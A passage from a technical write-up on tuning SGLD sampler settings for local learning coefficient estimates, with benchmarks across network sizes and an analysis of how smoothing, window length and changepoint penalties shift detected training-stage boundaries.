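Lau and colleagues take every step with SGLD and compute the acceptance probability a only as a diagnostic, for perhaps one step in twenty. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. They tell readers to increase the step size when the average is below that range. This must be a mistake, since they also explain that a low average indicates numerical error, which comes from steps that are too large.

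The quadratic loss from the previous section shows how to read the gauge. With P = nβh + γ, the ratio is exp( −(εP²/8)·(w′² − w²) ). If d directions share the same P, the average acceptance is about

1 − 0.1·√d·(εP)^(3/2)

as long as the shortfall is small. The shortfall grows with the number of directions, but the error that finite steps cause in the LLC estimate, a factor of 1/(1 − εP/4), does not. With 1,000 such directions, an average of 0.9 means that εP is 0.1 and the estimate is 2.6% too high. With a million directions, the same average means an error of only 0.25%. In the two-layer language model, the pull towards the checkpoint alone makes εP at least 0.1 in each of 3 million directions. An average of 0.9 would need about 0.007, so those settings would fail the test, even though the resulting error in the shallow directions is only 2.6%.

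A good score is also weak evidence that the estimate is right. Smaller steps always raise the average score, so a sampler that barely leaves the checkpoint scores nearly 1 and returns an estimate near zero. The test also doesn't detect how much γ suppresses shallow directions. It checks for steps that are too large, so exploration needs a separate check.

For the deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues tuned the settings once for each of six size classes, from about 1,000 parameters to 100 million. They kept γ at 1, but as network size increased they cut the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ and lengthened the chains from 10,000 steps to 50,000. Average acceptance varied from network to network, with a tail of low values that they take as a hint of unstable chains. They attribute the spread to differences in local geometry between networks and between regions of one network's parameter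 space. Checkpoints from a single training run also lie in different regions, so a stage detector that uses one set of settings throughout should show a similar spread in acceptance.

Some chains diverged. The results cover 99 or 100 networks in each size class up to a million parameters, 93 at 10 million and 54 at 100 million. Limited computing time also reduced these counts, and Lau and colleagues don't separate the two causes. The close agreement with theory therefore applies only to the networks on which the settings worked.

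### Negative estimates in the toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues first used the same settings (ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and chains of 500 steps) at every point of every training run. They could not tune for each critical point because they could not predict which ones a run would visit. At several high-loss critical points, the estimates were negative because the sampler had drifted to a region with lower loss. The estimates still ranked the critical points correctly from most to least degenerate.

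To get better values, they sorted the 18 known types of critical point into groups of three with similar loss and chose a step size for each group by hand. The steps ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the chains grew to 10,000 steps. They ran ten chains at each point and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point itself. They adjusted the step size until most chains in the group passed. None of the resulting estimates was negative. Exact values are available for three points to compare them with:

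| Critical point | Exact LLC | Estimate | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are 6% to 17% too high. The discard rule may contribute, because it removes the chains with the lowest losses, which raises the average of the rest. The exact LLC is the same at the last two points, but their estimates differ by 0.9. If a training run moved from the point with the higher estimate to the other, the estimated LLC would fall although the exact LLC stayed the same.

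Smaller steps stop the escapes mainly by keeping the sampler close to its starting point. With ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, a flat direction spreads by about 0.07 over 10,000 steps, compared with about 0.6 under the uniform settings. Smaller steps also make the estimate less sensitive. For chains of equal length that are too short to spread out fully, a direction needs 100 times the curvature to contribute the same share when the step size is 100 times smaller. The estimates for the hexagon and for the highest-loss squares therefore have very different curvature thresholds.

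Hand-tuning the settings for each group improves the values but would make a stage detector less reliable. If the step size changed whenever the network moved from one critical point to the next, the estimate could jump at that moment even if the LLC had not changed. The uniform settings gave impossible values at some checkpoints, but they used the same threshold everywhere and preserved the order, which matters more for finding boundaries.

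### Grid sweeps and loss traces

Hoogland and colleagues describe a calibration recipe that does not need a known LLC, using their regression transformer as the example. They rewrite the SGLD update so that each term has its own coefficient:

change in w = −β̃·g + γ̃·(w₀ − w) + random noise of variance ε

where g is the batch gradient, β̃ = ε·nβ/2 and γ̃ = ε·γ/2. At the final checkpoint they run the sampler for every combination of values on a grid. They want ε large enough for the estimate to converge within the chain, but not so large that it becomes unstable. Within that limit, they want γ as small as possible without letting chains escape, and β as large as possible up to the theoretical 1/log n.

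To judge a combination of settings, they plot a trace, the running LLC estimate after each sampler step, averaged over the chains. A healthy trace rises from zero and levels off. If the gradient term is too large, the trace explodes. In the quadratic example this happens when β̃h + γ̃ exceeds 2, so with their values of 0.01 for both β̃ and γ̃, the curvature h must exceed about 200. If ε is too small, the trace is still climbing when the chain ends. If the localization is too weak, the sampler escapes to a better optimum and the trace turns downwards, sometimes below zero.

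A running average understates late escapes. If the loss drops for the last fifth of a chain, the average moves by only a fifth of the drop. Lau and colleagues recommend inspecting the loss itself, which shows the full drop, and counting samples only after the loss has levelled off.

The two teams also handle escapes differently. Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps and longer chains. Hoogland and colleagues used a γ of about 67 for the regression transformer and at least 100 for the language model. The testbed probably explains much of the difference. Lau and colleagues based their advice mostly on deep linear networks, where the sampler starts at or near a global minimum and has little or no room to escape to lower loss, whereas a checkpoint in the middle of training nearly always has lower loss nearby.

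For the same reason, a sweep at the final checkpoint is not enough. Hoogland and colleagues also check the settings at some earlier checkpoints, where the geometry can be more complex and the chains less stable. A sweep at step 50,000, for example, would not show whether any direction at step 2,000 exceeded the curvature of about 180 at which the language model's sampler diverges. Checking only a few earlier checkpoints can also miss a short stage, as checks every 5,000 steps would miss the one between steps 6,500 and 8,500.

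Lau and colleagues took a similar shortcut with ResNet18, doing one calibration run for each set of experiments and using the resulting settings at every checkpoint. They removed negative or divergent estimates by hand, and report that these were too rare to change the curves and only widened the error bars. Each of their curves averages five training runs, so a missing value does little harm, but a detector applied to a single run has no other runs to fill the gap. If the failures cluster where the network is changing fastest, estimates will be missing near the boundaries the detector is meant to find.

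### A flat range of step sizes

Carroll and colleagues (2025) instead sweep the step size ε and look for a range where the estimate stays flat, because an estimate distorted by the step size should change when the step size does.

The quadratic example shows that an estimate can be flat over a wide range of ε and still be badly wrong. Suppose ε increases while γ, nβ and the chain length stay fixed. At small ε the chain is too short to spread out, so the estimate rises with ε. It then levels off, and finally rises again and diverges as the steps become too large. With the language model's γ and nβ, chains of 200 steps and early samples discarded, the contribution of a direction of curvature 0.1 is flat to within about 5% from ε ≈ 0.00015 to ε ≈ 0.0019. That contribution is about 0.011 instead of the correct 0.5, because the estimate has settled on the value that localization allows.

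The estimate levels off at smaller step sizes in steeper directions. For curvature 100, the flat range runs from about 0.000007 to 0.00008, which doesn't overlap with the range for curvature 0.1. No single ε suits both directions until the chains reach about 350 steps. Raising γ to 1,000 makes the ranges overlap with only 200 steps, but it cuts the shallow direction's contribution to 0.001 and the steep one's from 0.48 to 0.34. Adjusting γ until a flat range appears can therefore make the estimate worse.

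The result of the sweep also depends on which settings stay fixed. If ε varies while β̃ and γ̃ stay the same, as the grid of Hoogland and colleagues allows, then nβ falls in inverse proportion to ε. In the quadratic example, the average loss gap grows in proportion to ε, so the two changes cancel and the estimate is the same for every ε, even if it is wrong. Only non-quadratic parts of the loss can make it vary.

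Finding a range of ε where the estimate is flat at one checkpoint does not guarantee that such a range exists at another, and even a flat range at every checkpoint would not determine when a boundary occurs. Two values of γ that differ by a factor of ten could each give a flat range at every checkpoint and still place the same gradual change more than a thousand steps apart. Conversely, if raising ε multiplied every estimate in the run by the same factor, the sweep would not be flat, but the peaks and troughs would occur at the same steps.

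## Do sampler settings chosen on small networks work on larger ones?

Researchers usually tune the settings again. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) did so in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained a two-layer regression transformer with 2.65 million parameters, about 50 times as many as the one Hoogland and colleagues studied, and ran a new sweep over the sampler's step size.

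*From Global to Local* gives the most direct evidence on how samplers behave as networks grow. It compares five samplers on deep linear networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, varying the step size and keeping the other settings fixed. It can therefore show whether a step size that works at one network size also works at another, but not whether the same is true of γ or nβ.

### A benchmark with known answers

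Each test starts from a network that solves its regression task exactly. The program picks a random depth, a random width d and a random rank r of at most d/2, and sets every layer to a matrix that passes r dimensions through and blocks the rest. It then multiplies the layers by random invertible matrices, which changes the weights but not the LLC. Aoyagi's formula gives the exact LLC at these points, but not at the random weights that Lau and colleagues used.

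The sampler runs a single chain of 50,000 steps from this starting point, with batches of 500, γ = 1 and nβ ≈ 72,400, and averages over only the last 5,000 steps. The regression targets include Gaussian noise, which Lau and colleagues left out.

The benchmark scores each sampler in three ways. The relative error is (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low. The divergence rate is the share of runs that end in NaN ("not a number", the result of a numerical failure). The order preservation rate is the share of network pairs whose estimates are in the same order as their true LLCs.

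### What preconditioning does

RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD precondition, giving each parameter its own step size. AdamSGLD also replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. The other two samplers, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs.

RMSPropSGLD replaces ε, for parameter i, with

εᵢ = ε / (√vᵢ + a)

where vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient and a is a constant that prevents division by zero.

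With a quadratic loss, where the pull towards the checkpoint is negligible, the samples have variance 1/(nβh), so the gradient h·w has a typical size of √(h/(nβ)). Batch noise also grows as √h if the model's predictions match the data's true probabilities. Preconditioning therefore divides the step by a quantity proportional to √h, so εP, which determines the step error, grows as √h instead of h.

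Suppose the curvatures in a network span a factor of 10,000. Setting εP to 0.4 in the steepest direction keeps the step error there to about 11%, and the shallowest direction needs εPT ≈ 3 to reach 95% of its full spread. Plain SGLD would need 75,000 steps to meet both conditions, and RMSPropSGLD would need about 750. RMSPropSGLD saves fewer steps when the steep directions don't line up with individual parameters or when a is large compared with the gradients.

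Preconditioning complicates stage detection because it makes the step size depend on the checkpoint. If the gradients halve between two checkpoints, the steps double. This hardly matters in a long chain, but if the chain is too short for the shallow directions to spread out, their contributions double as well, and the LLC curve rises even if the geometry has not changed.

### Results from 100,000 to 100 million parameters

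| Size class | Layers | Width | Result at the most degenerate points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD look better, but the gap is less clear |
| 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD tolerate a wider range of step sizes |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | The same, with a clear margin |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | The same two are still best, by a narrower margin |

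In the 10M class, every sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size. Plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where many runs diverged, so its average covers only the runs that didn't, and those step sizes would leave no safety margin on a slightly steeper network. The preconditioned samplers work over a wider range of step sizes, so a step size chosen at one network size is more likely, though not guaranteed, to work at the next.

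The two preconditioned samplers fail differently when the step size is too high. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD returns estimates orders of magnitude larger than half the number of parameters, the highest value the LLC can take, and its loss traces show large spikes. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its traces show little sign of the problem. *From Global to Local* counts the abrupt failure as an advantage, which is reasonable when tuning on a network whose true LLC is unknown.

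### The best sampler on small networks is not the best on large ones

A separate experiment used networks of up to about 10,000 parameters and two kinds of starting point. "Special" points, which the main benchmark also used, are the most degenerate exact solutions. "Generic" points come from giving each layer its own random rank and are usually less degenerate. Computing the true LLC at a generic point requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which becomes infeasible for larger networks.

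On the small networks, SGHMC and SGNHT performed best across special and generic points. At special points in networks of a million parameters or more, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were better, so a researcher who chose a sampler on the small networks would have picked the wrong one for these points. Nobody can yet check whether the ranking also reverses at generic points in large networks, because the true values there can't be obtained.

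Errors also depended on the kind of point. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic points and too low at special ones. The preconditioned samplers were too high at generic points and at most slightly too high at special ones. A stage detector that uses either kind of sampler will therefore exaggerate the fall in the LLC if training moves a network from a generic region to a more degenerate one. The detector could also show a fall between two regions that have the same LLC but differ in their kind of degeneracy.

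*From Global to Local* does not explain the overestimates at generic points. One possible cause is that RMSPropSGLD lacks the correction needed when step size depends on position. Without it, a sampler visits each point in proportion to the intended density divided by the local step size. RMSPropSGLD takes smaller steps where gradients are larger, so it oversamples the steep sides of a valley, where the loss is higher. In a single quadratic direction without batch noise, a step inversely proportional to the current gradient would double the estimate. Batch noise and averaging over past gradients weaken the effect, so the real error should be smaller.

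Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC always equals half the local codimension, the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of exact solutions. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit. The loss L = w⁴, for example, has codimension 1 but an LLC of ¼, not ½. Localization suppresses quartic directions most strongly, and the benchmark cannot measure the resulting error at any network size.

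### Order preservation is easier than finding a stage

The order preservation rate looks like the right score for a stage detector, but the pairs of networks it compares are usually far apart. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD preserved order over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, especially on larger networks.

For a deep linear network with N layers of equal width, Aoyagi's formula gives, apart from a small correction,

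λ ≈ r·d − r²/2 + (d − r)²·(N + 1)/(4N)

In the 10M class, the LLC can therefore range from about 66,000 to 1.9 million, so only about 2 in 100 random pairs would differ by less than 3%. In the two-layer language model, a fall in the LLC marks the stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500. That fall is under 3% of the total rise, so a sampler could order nearly all of the benchmark's pairs correctly and still miss it.

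The benchmark is harder than a real training run in one respect. Its estimates come from different networks, so their errors don't cancel, whereas neighbouring checkpoints sampled from the same seed share more of their errors. A better test would use pairs of nearby points whose true LLCs differ by a few percent.

### The four-layer transformer

To see whether the findings hold outside linear networks, *From Global to Local* also tests plain SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on a language model. The model has four attention-only layers with eight heads each, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. It trained for 75,000 steps on a filtered part of the Pile. At checkpoints throughout training, the samplers estimated the LLC of the second head in the third layer, using step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003.

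Compared with plain SGLD, RMSPropSGLD produced similar LLC curves across a wider range of step sizes, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. The curves from plain SGLD were inconsistent. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned NaN, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

This is encouraging for RMSPropSGLD, but the head's four weight matrices contain only about 33,000 parameters, fewer than most networks in the main benchmark's smallest class. The test therefore tries the sampler on a new architecture but not on a larger sampling problem. Agreement between the curves shows that the estimates are stable, but it doesn't establish their accuracy because the true LLC is unknown.

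The same four ε values are also not equivalent for the two samplers, because RMSPropSGLD divides ε by the size of the gradients. At ε = 0.001, its actual steps may be much larger or smaller than those of plain SGLD. Plain SGLD might have given consistent curves at step sizes below 0.0001, which the test did not include. The paper lists no γ or nβ for this experiment, so readers cannot calculate the curvature threshold behind either set of curves.

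Neither experiment takes the settings from a small network, applies them unchanged to a larger one and compares the stage boundaries.

### Published settings differ by a factor of a million

The curvature threshold γ/nβ, at which a direction counts for half its full share, puts published settings on a common scale:

| Network | Source | ε | γ | nβ | Threshold | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
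| One-layer language model | Hoogland and colleagues | 0.003 | 300 | 21.7 | 13.8 | 200 |
| Two-layer language model | Hoogland and colleagues | 0.001 | 100 | 21.7 | 4.6 | 200 |
| Regression transformer, earlier version of the paper | Hoogland and colleagues | 0.0003 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 1.0 | 5,000 |
| Regression transformer, latest version | Hoogland and colleagues | 0.0003 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 0.20 | 5,000 |
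| Deep linear networks, about 1 million parameters | Lau and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 72,400 | 0.000014 | 50,000 |
| Deep linear networks, 100K to 100M | *From Global to Local* | Varied | 1 | 72,400 | 0.000014 | 50,000 |

The thresholds in the first and last rows differ by a factor of a million. The practical gap is smaller because short chains raise the threshold for Lau and colleagues' million-parameter networks to about 0.004, but that is still less than a thousandth of the threshold for the two-layer language model.

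The curvature threshold differs by a factor of three even between the two language models, which the same team tuned on the same kind of data. Using the one-layer model's settings on the two-layer model would make a direction whose curvature doubles every 500 training steps cross the threshold about 800 steps later. The sampler would also diverge at a curvature of about 48 instead of 180.

Some of these numbers are uncertain because papers report γ differently. Hoogland and colleagues use both the raw value and the product εγ/2. The earlier version of their paper labels the language-model values as εγ/2, but they must be raw, since a product of 100 or more would make the sampler diverge immediately. The latest version no longer gives two values of γ for the two-layer model, but its update formula still halves the pull. If the code does the same, the threshold is 2.3 instead of 4.6.

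The discrepancy is larger for the regression transformer. The earlier version lists both εγ/2 and ε·nβ/2 as 0.01, which makes γ equal to nβ and gives a threshold of 1. The latest version lists γ as 13.3 for the main estimates, a fifth of the earlier value, but a test of how much data the sampler needs still uses the old value. The temperature also doesn't follow the paper's own rule, nβ = m/log m, which gives about 148 for batches of 1,024, not 66.7.

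Copying the temperature can cause an even larger error. The settings table in *From Global to Local* lists β as 1/log n, or about 0.07, but the pseudocode needs nβ. Putting 0.07 into the pseudocode would raise the threshold from 0.000014 to 13.8. The earlier version of the language-model paper lists a temperature product of 0.0000217. If that product is taken literally as ε·nβ/2, the threshold is about 2,300.

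### Setting the temperature by batch size

Larger networks leave less memory for data, so the rule nβ = m/log m, where m is the number of sequences, can tie the threshold to network size. If only 32 sequences fit in memory instead of 100, nβ falls from 21.7 to 9.2. With γ still at 100, the threshold rises from 4.6 to 10.8. A curvature that doubles every 500 steps then crosses it about 600 steps later, so moving to a larger model would by itself delay the detected boundary.

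Reducing γ in the same proportion, to about 42, would keep the threshold at 4.6. It would also cut the error from a sloping checkpoint from 4.7·G² to 2·G², where G is the size of the gradient. But the sampler would spread by 0.15 in each flat direction instead of 0.1, making it easier to escape to a region with lower loss. A fixed threshold also assumes that the same curvature matters equally in both networks, which may not be true.

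### Scaling the pull to the size of the weights

Relative localization sets γ so that the sampler can move each weight by a fixed fraction of its typical size. Suppose two networks differ only in that the second has weights half as large, each with twice the effect. Its curvatures are four times as large, and relative localization makes γ four times as large too. With nβ unchanged, every direction contributes the same amount in both networks. With a fixed γ, the contributions would differ.

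Wider layers are a harder case. Common initialization schemes give each weight a variance of about 1/width, so when the width rises from 256 to 1,024, typical weights shrink from 0.063 to 0.031 and the relative rule raises γ fourfold. But the curvature for each weight stays about the same in a linear layer whose inputs keep the same size. A direction that was at the old threshold would contribute 0.1 instead of 0.25, and a curvature that doubles every 500 steps would cross the new threshold 1,000 steps later than it crossed the old one.

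Keeping γ at 100 is also a problem because it allows a flat weight to spread by 0.1, more than the typical initial weight at either width. Neither rule is right for every change in architecture, so it matters which one a researcher used when comparing boundaries between networks.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, treats the strength of the pull as part of what the sampler measures and repeats the measurement at several strengths. Cai writes it as a radius R, with γ = 1/R², and estimates the LLC from the variance of the loss:

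λ̂ = (nβ)² · variance of the loss over the samples

The variance estimate doesn't use the checkpoint's loss, which is useful in the middle of training, when lower loss is available nearby. But a slope in the loss still affects it. On a purely linear loss, the usual estimate is −(nβG)²/γ and the variance estimate is +(nβG)²/γ, even though the loss has no curvature.

The two estimators also respond to curvature differently. In the quadratic case the variance estimate is ½·(h/(h + γ/nβ))², so a direction reaches half its full share at about 2.4 times the usual threshold. If a direction's curvature doubled every 500 steps, a researcher who switched to the variance estimator and kept the same γ and nβ would see it reach half its full share more than 600 steps later.

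Cai tested the method on five training runs of small networks that classify handwritten digits. Batch noise can be subtracted by evaluating the loss on several fresh batches at the same sampler position. This noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The raw variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run, but after the subtraction, the curves dipped mid-training and then rose. Across four radii, 19 of the 20 combinations of run and radius showed an early fall and a late rise. The general shape therefore held across radii on these networks, but this criterion doesn't measure whether the turning point stayed at the same epoch, and the networks were all of the same kind.

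### Recomputing the settings from the curvature

Instead of copying numbers, a researcher can carry over a procedure. The first step is to measure the steepest curvature, h_max, at several checkpoints of the new network. This costs far less than a full sweep of the sampler. The quadratic calculation then gives a step size and a chain length:

ε = 0.4 / (nβ·h_max + γ)

T = 3 / (εγ) = 7.5 · (1 + h_max / threshold)

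The first formula keeps the step error in the steepest direction to about 11%. The second makes the chains long enough for the flat directions to reach 95% of their full spread. With the language model's γ and nβ and a steepest curvature of 100, ε is about 0.00018 and each chain needs about 170 steps. If the steepest curvature is 1,000, ε falls to about 0.000018 and each chain needs about 1,600 steps.

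Hoogland and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 10,000 total sampler steps per estimate to be enough at any model size. The formula for T supports this only if the ratio of the steepest curvature to the threshold stays the same as networks grow. They already use 50,000 steps, spread over 10 chains, for their own small regression transformer. For the deep linear networks, with a threshold of 0.000014, even a steepest curvature of 1 would require more than 500,000 steps per chain, about ten times as many as the benchmark runs.

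The researcher can also predict how far the sampler should travel. On a loss that doesn't slope or curve downwards, the mean squared distance from the checkpoint should be at most about the number of parameters divided by γ. For the two-layer language model, the typical distance should therefore be at most about 170. A chain that goes much further has taken steps that are too large or has escaped. The check is coarse because poor sampling in a few steep directions hardly changes the total squared distance over 3 million parameters.

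With this procedure, the researcher still has to choose the threshold. Changes in curvature show up earlier in the estimate when the threshold is lower, but when the steepest curvature is far above the threshold, halving the threshold nearly doubles the number of sampler steps at every checkpoint.

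## How much do smoothing, window length and penalty move a boundary?

The sampler produces one LLC estimate per checkpoint, and the remaining settings control how the detector converts these estimates into boundary times. Changing these settings takes seconds, whereas rerunning the sampler takes hundreds of GPU-hours. But the changes can move a boundary by more than a thousand steps, and some determine whether the detector finds it at all.

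### The plateau rule

To find where the LLC curve goes flat, Hoogland and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to the estimates, which in effect replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours. They then compute the slope of the fitted curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes less as training goes on.

Where the curve flattens without turning, they count a point as a boundary if the absolute value of its slope is below a tolerance and smaller than at neighbouring points. Without the second condition, several adjacent checkpoints could each count as a boundary.

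Judging by the net changes in the LLC, two of the regression transformer's boundaries depend on the tolerance, like those at steps 900 and 17,000 in the language model. One is at step 1,000, between two rises, and the other is at step 126,000, between two falls. The tolerance only determines whether such a boundary exists. The boundary is placed where the slope is smallest, and that point depends on the time axis.

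The slope against log time is the slope against steps multiplied by the step number t. If one is zero, so is the other, so peaks and troughs are the same on both axes. Slopes that are merely small are not the same, as the averages for the language model show:

| Stage | Change in LLC | Slope per 1,000 steps | Slope per unit of log time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 (0–900) | +26.4 | 29.3 | Undefined at step 0 |
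| LM2 (900–6,500) | +22.5 | 4.0 | 11.4 |
| LM3 (6,500–8,500) | −1.57 | −0.79 | −5.9 |
| LM4 (8,500–17,000) | +8.62 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| LM5 (17,000–50,000) | +1.77 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

The average slope in LM1 is more than 500 times that in LM5 when measured against steps, so a tolerance loose enough to detect a plateau at step 900 could treat most of the later run as flat. The four defined slopes differ by less than a factor of eight when measured against log time, so one tolerance can work for the whole run. Even then, noise can create a boundary almost anywhere in LM5 if the tolerance is above 1.6. Hoogland and colleagues note that LM5 may divide further, and it did in three of their five repeated runs, but they draw no conclusions because the estimates are so noisy late in training.

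The choice of axis also moves the plateaus that depend on the tolerance. Suppose the slope against steps is smallest at step 17,000 and rises as a parabola, doubling 6,800 steps to either side. Multiplying by t gives the slope against log time, which has its minimum at about step 15,400. If the slope against steps took 10,000 steps to double, the slope against log time would have no local minimum, and the boundary would disappear.

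The time axis and the tolerance affect only boundaries where the slope doesn't change sign, but smoothing and checkpoint spacing can also move or remove peaks and troughs, where it does.

### Smoothing and checkpoint spacing

The fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500 spans only 0.27 units of log time, between two much larger rises, and smoothing mixes those rises into the fall. Smoothing a simplified curve with a Gaussian window shows by how much. The curve rises, falls and rises again in straight lines against log time, with the average slopes from the table. The last column gives the random error in the slope halfway through the fall, assuming checkpoints every 100 steps and an independent error of 1 in each LLC estimate.

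| Window width (standard deviation, log time) | Width in steps near 7,400 | Peak | Trough | Slope halfway | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,500 | 8,500 | −5.9 | – |
| 0.05 | 370 | 6,640 | 8,300 | −5.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.10 | 740 | 6,800 | 8,080 | −2.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.14 | 1,040 | None | None | +0.2 | 0.8 |

The two boundaries move towards each other as the window widens, and they meet and vanish at a width of about 0.14. A real curve bends gradually, so its neighbouring rises are flatter near the boundaries, and the boundaries would remain detectable under somewhat more smoothing.

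Less smoothing keeps the fall but leaves more noise. With an error of 1 per estimate, the halfway slope is never much more than twice its random error, whatever the window width. An error of that size is plausible. Repeating the regression transformer's estimates with different sampler seeds gave a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. That is about 2.5% of the LLC's highest value, and 2.5% of the language model's LLC at step 6,500 would be about 1.2. The regression transformer's trough at step 320,000 depends on a later rise of only 3.56, which is less than one standard deviation.

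More checkpoints help only if the smoothing combines them, because the slope between two neighbouring estimates gets noisier as they get closer together. At step 7,400, an error of 0.1 in each estimate gives the raw slope an error of about 10 with checkpoints every 100 steps, and about 100 with checkpoints every 10 steps.

The amount of smoothing in a Gaussian process depends on its length scale (the distance over which the curve is assumed to vary), its assumed noise level and the density of the checkpoints. The fit averages over a narrower range where checkpoints are dense or the assumed noise is low. Checkpoints every 100 steps give about 9 estimates per unit of log time at step 900 and 170 at step 17,000, so a fit on the log axis with fixed settings smooths the early boundary more than the late one. If the fit is against steps instead, a window of 1,000 steps that suits step 17,000 would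 cover the whole first stage.

Changing the checkpoint spacing while keeping the other settings may therefore change the smoothing unintentionally. Some spacings cannot show the stage at all. If a run saves checkpoints only at powers of two, the first 900 steps have ten checkpoints after step 0, but the interval from 6,500 to 8,500 has only one, at step 8,192, and no choice of smoothing can recover a fall from a single point.

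### Changepoint penalties

Changepoint methods don't use the slope. They divide the curve into segments, fit each one separately, and choose the division that minimises

total cost = sum of the segments' fitting errors + penalty × number of boundaries

Without a penalty, adding a boundary would almost always improve the fit, and the best division would put every checkpoint in its own segment. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) uses the term "linear penalty" for a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of boundaries.

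*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), a common algorithm for this problem. PELT works through the curve from left to right. For each checkpoint v, it considers every earlier checkpoint u as the possible end of the previous segment, and adds together the best cost up to u, the cost of fitting one segment from u + 1 to v, and the penalty. The smallest sum is the best cost up to v. PELT also discards any u that can't be the best choice for any later checkpoint, which makes it fast on long series.

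PELT finds the exact minimum, so its answer depends only on the fitting error, the penalty and any minimum segment length. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) notes that the user must choose the penalty in advance. Binary segmentation is a faster approximation that splits the curve at the best single point, then splits the pieces. It can return different boundaries from PELT at the same penalty. The extra speed rarely matters for training curves, because a run with 500 checkpoints has only about 125,000 possible segments.

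If the method fits each segment with its mean and measures the squared error, a short calculation gives the rule for accepting a boundary. Suppose n₁ checkpoints have mean μ₁ and the next n₂ have mean μ₂, with Δ = μ₂ − μ₁. A single segment would have the mean

μ = (n₁μ₁ + n₂μ₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The n₁ points are then off by an extra Δ·n₂/(n₁ + n₂), and the n₂ points by Δ·n₁/(n₁ + n₂). Squaring these, multiplying by the number of points and adding gives the improvement from a boundary:

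improvement = Δ² · n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

The method accepts the boundary if this exceeds the penalty. A common choice of penalty is 2σ²·log n, where σ is the standard deviation of the random error in each estimate and n is the number of checkpoints. The cases below all have a true shift of Δ = 1:

| Case | Checkpoints before and after | Improvement | Penalty | Accepted | Smallest shift accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
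| 100 checkpoints, σ = 1 | 50, 50 | 25 | 9.2 | Yes | 0.61 |
| Three times the noise | 50, 50 | 25 | 83 | No | 1.82 |
| Change after the fifth checkpoint | 5, 95 | 4.75 | 9.2 | No | 1.39 |
| Twice as many checkpoints | 100, 100 | 50 | 10.6 | Yes | 0.46 |
| Twice as many, early change | 10, 190 | 9.5 | 10.6 | No | 1.06 |

A penalty tuned on a testbed therefore depends on the noise in that testbed. If a researcher uses the same penalty of 9.2 on a larger network with three times the noise, the method accepts false boundaries instead of missing the shift. Splitting a flat curve at any given point then improves the fit by more than 9.2 about 31% of the time, and with 99 possible points a false boundary is almost certain.

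Early changes are hard to detect however long the training run is. The improvement can never exceed n₁Δ², where n₁ is the number of checkpoints before the change and Δ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation after the fifth checkpoint can therefore bring an improvement of at most 5. Only saving more checkpoints before the change would help. In the language model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps leaves 9 estimates for the first stage and 330 for the last.

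A detector can find the right number of boundaries and still put them in the wrong places. If it places a boundary k checkpoints late, those k points fall in a segment whose mean is off by Δ, the size of the shift, which adds about kΔ² to the squared error. Noise with standard deviation σ changes this by about 2Δσ√k in either direction, so errors of up to 4σ²/Δ² checkpoints are common. For a shift of one standard deviation, that is four checkpoints, which is 400 steps if the run saves every 100 steps, or a factor of 16 in step count if it saves at powers of two.

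The shape fitted to each segment can matter even more than the penalty, because an LLC curve is mostly slopes, not steps between flat levels. Suppose the LLC rises steadily by 8.62 over the 85 checkpoints of LM4, with σ = 1, and the penalty for the whole run of 500 checkpoints is 12.4. The best penalised fit with flat levels splits this rise into four flat segments, with three boundaries inside it. The plateau rule reports only the ends of the rise, at 8,500 and 17,000. To find those ends, a changepoint method would have to fit straight lines and penalise changes of slope.

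*Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) gives a method for computing the best division for every penalty in a range, so a researcher doesn't have to fix one penalty. In the first case in the table, the boundary remains at every penalty up to 25. A boundary that appeared only at penalties from 9 to 10 would be there because of the penalty chosen.

### Sliding windows and online detection

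A sliding-window detector compares the w checkpoints before each point with the w checkpoints after it. The improvement formula then gives Δ²·w/2, so detecting a shift of one standard deviation at a penalty of 9.2σ² takes at least 19 checkpoints on each side. With checkpoints every 100 steps, the detector cannot test any point before step 1,900, so it cannot find the boundary at step 900. The stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500 has about 20 checkpoints, so a window of 19 barely fits inside it. A longer window would mix the fall in that stage with the rises around it, much as heavier smoothing does.

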